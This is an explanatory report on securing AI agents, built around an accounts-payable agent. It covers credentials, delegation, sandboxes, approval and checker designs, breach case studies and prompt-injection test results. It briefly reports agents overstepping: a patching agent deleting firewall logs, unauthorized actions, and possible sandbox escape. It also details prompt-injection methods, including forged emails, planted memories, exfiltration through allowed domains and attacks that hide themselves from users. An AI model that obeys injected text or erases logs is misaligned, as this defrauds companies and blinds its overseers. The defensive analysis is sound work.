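A gateway can add the credential after the model proposes a call. In the address example, the proposed call contains only the supplier's number and the new address. The agent's software sends it to the gateway with proof of the agent's identity. The gateway checks with the policy decision point, obtains a token for the register, attaches it and forwards the call. Before passing back the reply, the gateway removes any credential it contains, for instance in an error message. The model does not hold the token, so an attacker could not obtain it by emailing the model instructions to reveal it, but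 could still try to make the agent send a harmful call through the gateway.

The model may still see secrets elsewhere, such as in files the agent reads. NIST also warns about elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. An agent could use it to ask for a password, and the user might provide one. The protocol's documentation warns against requesting sensitive information this way, but users also need to know that they shouldn't be asked for it.

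A gateway also gathers many credentials in one place. It should preferably request short-lived tokens as needed instead of storing permanent ones, so that an attacker who breaks in gets less.

### Withdrawing access

The manufacturer can cancel one token, the agent's permission to act for one clerk, or the agent's whole identity. Canceling an access token does little if the agent still has a refresh token. Removing the agent from the company's registry should end all of its access if each service refuses unlisted agents and keys, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise.

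How quickly a canceled token stops working depends on how services check tokens. Many tokens carry the issuer's signature, so a service can verify them quickly without contacting the issuer. But the service then can't detect a cancellation, so it accepts the token until it expires. A service can instead check with the issuer or the policy decision point each time a token is used. Short lifetimes also help, because a ten-minute token can be used for at most ten minutes after it is canceled.

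In token exchange, an agent trades one token for a new one. Jones and colleagues don't require a server to cancel the new token when it cancels the original, so a company should test whether disabling a clerk's account also stops tokens already issued to agents from working.

### Delegation from agent to agent

The rules are much less settled when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the manufacturer adds an onboarding agent that is allowed to enter bank details because it sets up new suppliers. The accounts-payable agent is not allowed to enter them, but it can ask the onboarding agent for help with a clerk's request.

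If the authorization server checks only the clerk and the onboarding agent, it will issue a token for changing bank details, because both are allowed to change them. A hijacked accounts-payable agent would then have used the onboarding agent to gain access that the company had denied it. The token exchange standard doesn't prevent this. A token can list the earlier agents in a chain, but only for information. Under the standard, services must base their decisions on the user and the current agent.

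The remedy is for permissions to shrink, or at least not grow, at each handover. The server would check each request against the incoming token, the clerk's permissions and the new agent's permissions. NIST mentions a specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry this kind of context along a chain of calls but is still in development. The agencies want delegations to have expiry timers and a record of who granted what to whom, and they want to stop agents from changing their own privileges. They don't specify a common format for those records, so two vendors could follow the advice and be unable to read each other's records.

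NIST has started work on some of these gaps. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to handle an agent acting "on behalf of" someone, and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action and convey what it intends to do. They proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and demonstrating them with commercial products. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a November talk by co-author Galluzzo (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

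The project is still at the planning stage. In mid-November its web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE, the NIST center responsible, had published a summary of the responses but was still gathering views before drafting a project description. The first phase will cover agents inside companies but not agents from untrusted outside sources, so for now the project will offer little help if a supplier's agent starts negotiating with the manufacturer's purchasing agent.

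The problem is harder for consumer services, because they don't control which agents their customers use. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to give agents credentials linked to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. Until there is an easier option, many people will probably keep giving agents their passwords.

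### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift connect to those companies' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many firms keep customer records and support requests.

In August 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many Salesforce accounts between August 8 and August 18. Google estimated that more than 700 organizations may have been affected. The attackers searched the data for passwords and access keys to other services, which customers had sometimes included in support requests. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled Drift's tokens on August 20.

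Salesloft later said an investigation by the security firm Mandiant had found that the attackers were in the GitHub account holding the company's source code between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

Ordinary credential handling was at fault here. The attackers didn't need to trick Drift's model, because they could call Salesforce directly with the tokens. A calendar program with the same access could have been exploited the same way. Drift's AI features mattered only because they gave companies a reason to connect it to so much data. People could more reasonably disagree about how to divide the blame between Salesloft, which lost the tokens, and customers that had granted broad access or left passwords in support requests.

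One customer, the identity software company Okta, reported that someone tried to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Tokens bound to a key might have protected the other customers, as long as the attackers couldn't also steal the keys from Drift's systems.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it, as AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reported. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes Binance's own account of how the attackers got in:

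- **June:** An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
- **September:** A fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malware that the computer's security software missed.
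- **October 20:** From that computer, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of the first engineer and a third. The first engineer's machine held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs.
- **October 29:** Working from the third engineer's computer with the first engineer's stolen credentials, the attackers deployed a container and started the theft.

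According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the script targeted the service that authorizes transfers from Binance's wallets. The first transfers took four minutes, but others continued for nearly four hours. AsiaOne reported that Binance had to build new procedures for revoking authorizations during the theft.

Much of this was ordinary credential handling. Changing the engineer's credentials in June didn't help for long, because by October a powerful new token was on the replacement computer. The stolen credentials also worked from a colleague's machine. Binding them to a key in the first engineer's computer would have prevented that, but the attackers also controlled that computer and might have used the credentials there. A deployment credential that Binance issued only for an approved change would have hindered them more.

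People disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells software for detecting suspicious activity in video calls. Segal considers the use of Binance's own AI tool the only new element. He attributes the rest to familiar methods, including credential reuse and an overly broad deployment permission, and says "none of it required a model." Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, quoted by Muncaster, focuses on what developers can download and run on company laptops.

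Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames AI more directly. Vibe coding means having an AI write software from plain-language requests. But according to Binance, the malicious code came from a search advertisement and a fake recruiter, so the headline seems overstated.

The biggest uncertainty is whether, on October 20, the attackers gave the AI tool instructions it should have refused or simply used the access to colleagues' computers that came with it. Binance's published account is unclear on this point. Binance later rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool's permissions were at least part of the problem. If so, a better model might not have helped, but limiting the tool to the computer of the engineer using it would have forced the attackers to find another way to reach the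 wallet team.

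## Limiting what a hijacked or mistaken agent can do

Tight credentials limit which systems an agent can reach, but a hijacked agent can still misuse the access it has. Since filters and training won't stop every attack, the manufacturer should assume that its accounts-payable agent will one day act on a forged email, and work out how much damage that could cause.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends estimating an agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Once the accounts-payable agent can no longer change bank details, the most harm it can do to the company's money is to prepare false payments that wait for a clerk's decision.

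The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, divides controls into two kinds. Deterministic controls apply a fixed rule, such as a firewall that blocks every address not on a list. Probabilistic controls, such as a classifier that looks for injected instructions, are right most of the time. The Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends putting deterministic limits outside the model's reasoning, where nothing in the context can override them. It treats classifiers as a useful addition because fixed rules strict enough to work alone may make an agent much less useful. The brief draws on discussions with security experts and doesn't measure how well any control works.

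### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker's text can make such an agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker. EchoLeak worked because Microsoft's Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions completely.

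Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person, or another reliable check, has to approve what it does.

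Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. The accounts-payable agent has no tool for sending anything outside the company, so it might pass Willison's test, as long as nobody displays its answers in a way that leaks data. But it fails Meta's test because it reads strangers' email, sees confidential prices, and can edit records and prepare payments.

| Element to remove | How | What the manufacturer loses |
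|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Suppliers enter amounts, dates and order numbers in a web form, and the agent never sees their email | Emailed invoices, and any question or correction in ordinary language |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent sorts the mail but can't open orders or supplier records | Matching invoices to orders, which is most of the job |
| Changes and outside communication | The agent compares documents and makes suggestions, and a clerk enters every change | Automatic address corrections and payment preparation |

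The last option fits best because the agent would still do the reading and matching. If a clerk needs one minute to enter a payment, the department's 60 invoices a day would take an hour. The company could recover most of that hour by letting the agent prepare a payment only when the payment system confirms that the payee, account and amount match its own records. This would count as the "reliable check" that Meta allows in place of a person.

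Meta acknowledges that the rule has limits. It doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. One of Meta's examples of a compliant design is a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only trusted material, but it could still delete a database by accident. Some popular uses, such as background jobs that nobody watches, don't fit the rule well.

Meta's rule also applies to one session at a time, but planted memories can persist into later sessions. The manufacturer should therefore treat any saved note based on an email as untrusted content.

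### CaMeL: a planner that never reads the email

Willison proposed a way to keep untrusted text from choosing actions in 2023. In this "dual-LLM" pattern, one model plans and has access to the tools but never reads untrusted material, while a second model reads that material but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds tracking of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle an invoice like this:

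1. A clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice if it matches the order. The planning model sees this request and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and order number, look up the order, compare them, and prepare a payment to the account on file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the amount, the interpreter passes the email to the second model, which returns only the requested values.
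4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the labels. It could refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email.

A forged email can't add a step, because the planner finished before any model read the email. The email can still give a false amount, so the company needs to compare that amount with the order. The labels provide a reliable record of each value's source, which an ordinary agent lacks.

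*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on simulated office tasks. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

The loss of function is harder to measure. Nikolaou and colleagues gave CaMeL 97 ordinary tasks with no attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49. Of the 48 failures, 22 came from plans that didn't do what the user wanted, and CaMeL's policies blocked most of the rest. They didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so the model itself may have caused some of the failures. They expect stronger planners to do better, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version of CaMeL only modestly reduced what the strongest models could do.

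*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows how closely security and loss of function are connected, using the example of an agent that drafts a reply from private notes. Without labels, hostile text can make the reading model copy the notes into the reply, which the agent then sends. With labels, the policy blocks every reply drafted this way, including harmless ones, because they all draw on the notes.

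Labels can also miss information that leaks through the choice of action. Suppose a program emails a supplier only if the company's secret price limit is above $10,000. Even if the email doesn't mention the limit, its arrival reveals that the limit is above $10,000. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies such a gap in CaMeL's tracking, and CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close it.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

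Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. Their demonstration used three agents, all running CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction. The second, a coordinator, summarized the details in a request to the third, which was supposed to send the details to a colleague. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and the agent also emailed the data to an outsider.

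The manufacturer would have the same problem if its purchasing agent pasted a supplier's description into a request to the accounts-payable agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, which reduced attack success to 0.0% in their tests.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool, so it can enforce rules about order, such as "never prepare a payment before looking up the purchase order". It caught all seven unsafe plans in a simulated security team's workflow, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeL's checks are still needed because some facts, such as who can read a shared file, may be known only when the plan runs.

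Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are a harder case, because a planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for likely situations. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL's usual test tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but they could influence which branch the agent took. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead it to a malicious site.

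Foerster and colleagues note that these designs also work poorly when the untrusted material specifies the steps, as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a customer's email. The designs work better for invoice processing, because the steps are nearly the same every time.

### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can use. It is particularly important for agents that run code, because code can bypass the limits built into individual tools. OpenAI warns that the software around a model doesn't necessarily provide any isolation.

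The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the Centre recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk agents and networks that, where possible, block all connections except those on an approved list. It also warns that an agent may escape through a weakness in its sandbox, so operators need to be able to halt it immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

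The accounts-payable agent's list could be very short: the mail server, the order database, the supplier register, the payment system and the model provider. But even a short list can leave a way out, as several cases that Willison collected show:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could reach only listed sites, but one of them was Anthropic's own service for developers. Researchers showed that hostile text could make the agent upload a user's files there, into an attacker's account.
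- Salesforce's list of approved image sources included a web domain that had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data through it.
- Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, allowed by default a site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests.

The first case shows why a list of site names isn't enough. The UK Centre also suggests service-aware proxies, which could allow uploads to the company's own account and block uploads to anyone else's. Email is difficult for the same reason. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox won't stop an agent that may send mail from putting confidential data in a plausible message. Checking where the data came from might prevent this.

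Willison thinks an agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three elements to remove. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a "Lockdown Mode" that restricts outgoing requests. Hostile text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode, and OpenAI's security chief said the mode isn't meant for everyone because it limits what ChatGPT can do.

### Protected logs and reversible actions

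An agent that can edit its own logs can destroy the evidence of an attack, as in the agencies' example of the patching agent that deleted firewall logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise running agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. At the manufacturer, the supplier register and payment system can send their log entries to a separate server for which the agent has no credential. The agent may also keep notes of what it did, but an investigator should check them against the server's logs.

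Returning an agent to an earlier version can stop it from repeating a mistake but doesn't undo what it has already done, so the systems it acts on need their own way to reverse its changes. For example, the supplier register can keep every old address, and a deleted record can stay recoverable for 30 days.

A payment is hard to reverse, but a company can delay it. If the manufacturer waits two working days before the first payment to any new account, the real supplier or a clerk has time to notice a fraud, though some suppliers will get their money two days later. A delay doesn't help with stolen data. The company can't undo a disclosure, so it has to prevent it, whereas it can correct some other kinds of damage afterwards.

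### Human approval

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, 12 of which have a high impact, such as a first payment to a new supplier. A person who spent 30 seconds on each action would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to approve all 400, but only 6 minutes to approve the 12. Even spending five minutes on each of the 12 would take only an hour. The agent shouldn't choose which actions need approval, because a hijacked agent could classify a fraudulent payment as routine.

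People often approve requests without reading them properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

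The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check called auto mode. Still, the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so the result is bad news even for a company that asks for only 12 approvals a day. The Frontier Model Forum worries that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

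The reviewer's task may matter as much as the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of requests for single actions. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read them. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. At the manufacturer, a clerk approving a new bank account should have to record whom they phoned and at what number, which is harder to do without thinking than clicking "OK".

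Automated approval is the main alternative. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each of the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, including 800 that a tester had approved. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

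For routine work, this is strong evidence that a classifier is better than a tired person. But the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and in a separate test with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, it missed 7% even after improvements. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but most of that result comes from the models' own resistance, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

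Willison accepts auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts any such check could catch a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of running its tests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Another reason for the manufacturer to be cautious is that a classifier given only the agent's proposed action might not flag a payment to a fraudster. Such a payment looks like any other, whereas dangerous commands are often recognizable.

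### Having a second agent check the first

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

How much a second agent helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

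P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled, if the first was)

Suppose a forged email fools the first agent 10% of the time. If the second agent is also fooled 10% of the time, regardless of whether the first was, only 1% of forged emails get past both. But if both agents read the same email and run on the same model, text that fools one will probably fool the other. If 80% of the emails that fool the first agent also fool the second, 8% of forged emails get past both, and the second agent adds very little protection.

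Using a different model as the checker may help, because an attack designed for one model often works less well on another. But attackers can plan for the checker. Foerster and colleagues considered having an independent model confirm what their screen-reading agent had seen, then devised an attack that altered an advertisement's pixels so that the screenshot, the page's code and the first model's answer all looked legitimate.

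It is safer if the checker never sees the hostile text. The manufacturer's checking agent could receive the clerk's original request, the proposed payment and the company's own records, but not the supplier's email. It shouldn't see the first agent's explanation either, since that might repeat the attacker's argument. But the checker then can't notice anything odd about the email itself. The agencies don't discuss this trade-off.

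OpenAI advises against relying on a review model alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically. Ordinary code should check whether an account number matches the one on file, because a persuasive email can't change the result. A checking agent is more useful where no simple rule exists, such as when deciding whether an invoice for "technical services" belongs to an order for spare parts. The manufacturer could let that agent hold a payment but never release one, so an attacker who fooled it would still have to get past the other checks.

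## Testing an agent against attack

The manufacturer has limited what its accounts-payable agent can do and now needs to test whether the limits work. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on the test. The developers of one defense against prompt injection reported a rate of 2%, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported 96% for the same defense under a stronger attack.

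### Setting up a test

A test starts with a harmful outcome that ordinary software can detect. For example, a database query can check whether the payment system contains a payment to an account that isn't on file. "The agent fell for it" is too vague to check this way. The manufacturer's threat model includes several suitable outcomes, such as changed bank details and a false note in the agent's memory.

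Testers should place the attacks where outsiders' text enters the system, which for this agent means suppliers' emails and attachments, order descriptions and saved notes. Typing hostile text into the clerk's chat window would test something else, because the agent is supposed to follow the clerk's instructions. The test should run on a copy of the system with dummy accounts.

Recording both what the model proposed and what happened helps testers see which safeguards stopped an attack. If 300 attacks lead the model to propose 12 changes of bank details and the supplier register rejects all 12, the attack success rate is 4% for the model and 0% for the system. The company would lose nothing in this case, but it learns that it relies on the register's check to stop the attacks that the model doesn't.

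An agent that refuses every task also has an attack success rate of 0%, so the test has to include ordinary work. Suppose the manufacturer compares its current agent with a version that has a stricter filter:

| | Current agent | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that led to a false payment awaiting release | 6 of 300 (2%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| Ordinary invoices handled correctly | 285 of 300 (95%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |

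At 60 invoices a day, clerks would handle 3 by hand with the current agent and 18 with the stricter filter. If the payment system's own checks would have stopped all six false payments, the filter may not be worth the extra work. Testers should also run some ordinary tasks during an attack, because an agent that stops at every suspicious email won't pay a thief but lets anyone who can email it delay the company's payments.

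A new model, a new tool or rewritten instructions can change the results, so the manufacturer should repeat the test after each change. It should rerun every attack that has ever worked and also write new ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular "red team" exercises (attacks on a system on its owner's behalf) that specifically target how agents behave. They also want operators to test their procedures for containing a compromised agent.

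### What a rate means over many attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes *n* of them succeeds at least once with probability:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, which is the 63% chance mentioned earlier.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
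|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Email is almost free to send, so an attacker can easily afford 100 attempts unless somebody notices the early ones.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate for one attempt would imply 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

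One likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If attacks never work in 90 of 100 scenarios and work 10% of the time in the other 10, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded at least once in about 10 of them, rather than the 63 expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate. A buyer can't tell from the average whether its own agent faces scenarios like the 90 or the 10. Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, increasing the number of scenarios in which repeated attempts succeed.

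Even if every attempt in a test fails, the true success rate could be above zero. At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with *n* failures and no successes is the value of *p* that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 300 failures, that is just under 1%, and a rate close to 1% would give a persistent attacker the 63% chance above. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, so the manufacturer would need about 3,000 failures and no successes to support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%.

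This bound holds only for attacks like those in the test. Testing an agent on three hundred rewordings of one forged email provides almost no evidence about how it would handle a poisoned order description.

### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

AgentDojo, released in 2024, became one of the best-known shared tests for comparing defenses. It gives an agent realistic tasks, such as handling email or bank transfers, and puts hostile instructions in the results of its tool calls. It scores whether the attack succeeds and whether the agent completes the ordinary task. The paper describes AgentDojo as a "dynamic environment" to which others can add attacks, but many later studies only reran the existing ones.

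Testing against a fixed set of attacks makes a defense look stronger than it is, because its developers can study those attacks first. They may train a model on similar examples or adjust a filter until it catches every attack in the set. A real attacker can study the finished defense and keeps changing the attack until something works.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defenses had success rates near zero. The researchers used automated methods that propose an attack, run it against the defended system, score the result and use the score to write the next attempt. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defenses.

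Three of the defenses show the gap on AgentDojo itself:

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell what to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

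Filters did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four tested, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Another defense, MELON, runs the agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. Attacks designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and attacks designed to evade it succeeded 95% of the time.

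The human contestants still outperformed the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios. Together, the contestants succeeded in all of them. A company that runs only an automated tool and finds no successful attacks should therefore be cautious about the result.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and sometimes the filter's own confidence scores, so these rates don't predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Two of the 12 defenses also address a different problem, users who try to get forbidden content out of a model. More importantly for the manufacturer, all 12 are meant to prevent or detect manipulation of the model. None limits what a manipulated agent can do, so the study is not evidence against tight permissions or designs such as CaMeL.

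### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's AI center (now called CAISI) and several model developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

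The organizers wrote 41 scenarios covering agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each, an agent was partway through a harmless task, and the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. The participant had to use that content to make the agent take a specific harmful action related to the task. In one scenario, the agent was checking for urgent email, and the participant had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave the message out of its summary.

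In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it also stayed hidden. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack. This test is stricter than one that counts only the action, but also closer to what a user would see.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

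The success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' study also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The success rate was 12.8% across the 67,634 submissions but 3.2% across all attempts, which included many experiments that participants had given up on.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model only with attacks that worked on weak ones can therefore make it look invulnerable. One family of nearly identical attacks, which present the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

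More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and models' scores on a difficult science exam was weak and could easily have been due to chance. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more.

Unlike a stranger emailing the manufacturer, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since many participants were beginners, and a skilled attacker who concentrated on one company might do better than the average participant. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to fool.

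Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026 with newer models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, a three-week public contest with large prizes also covers complete agent products, which include the software around the model and are closer to what companies buy.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions because they worked on many models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most other models.

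Fable 5.1's 0.1% is a large improvement over 2025, but it measures resistance to attacks written for other models. Anthropic says it leaves the models targeted in the competitions out of the comparison because models do worse on attacks written for them.

The rate reported in the card also varies with the type of tool. After 15 attempts, it was 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for ordinary tool calls. The accounts-payable agent uses ordinary tool calls, the group with the lowest rate. If the company later replaced the payment tool with an agent that clicks through the bank's website, the overall rate of 1.0% would understate the risk.

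Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection, but with other filters that pass some requests to an older model. The older model handled 23% of all runs and about half of the runs involving code. The success rate was about the same for both models, so using the older model probably made little difference to the result. Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November, and a buyer should check its model card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

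Results from benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, taken from the card published at the model's release in July. In September, Anthropic gave 4.8% for the same model. Between July and September, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began requiring outside testers to leave its blocking filters on.

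In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content, succeeded more often than direct attacks, which arrive through the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, compared with 3.77% for indirect ones. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's results as 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, so 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts. The 99.99% figure alone is therefore of little use in judging the security of an agent that reads suppliers' email, where attacks would be indirect.

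### Has any defense withstood adaptive attackers?

The strongest candidate for an agent that resists attack is Opus 5 in a web browser. The Decoder reports that no attacks on it succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's testing. The previous model, Opus 4.8, did far worse when Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack it in 129 web environments kept out of training. VentureBeat put the attack success rate against that browser agent at about 31% before safeguards.

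A drop from 31% to zero would be hard to explain by luck. But by the arithmetic above, the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, and Anthropic was testing its own product. A better test would use attackers who have full knowledge of the safeguards and no connection to Anthropic.

OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says this training made GPT-5.6 "highly resistant" to GPT-Red. The method has a good precedent in image recognition. According to Nasr and colleagues, the training that produced real robustness there kept generating new attacks instead of reusing a fixed set. But that robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training. Resistance to GPT-Red is also a weak test of GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red helped to train it. The memory attacks by Yang and colleagues still worked on one version of GPT-5.6.

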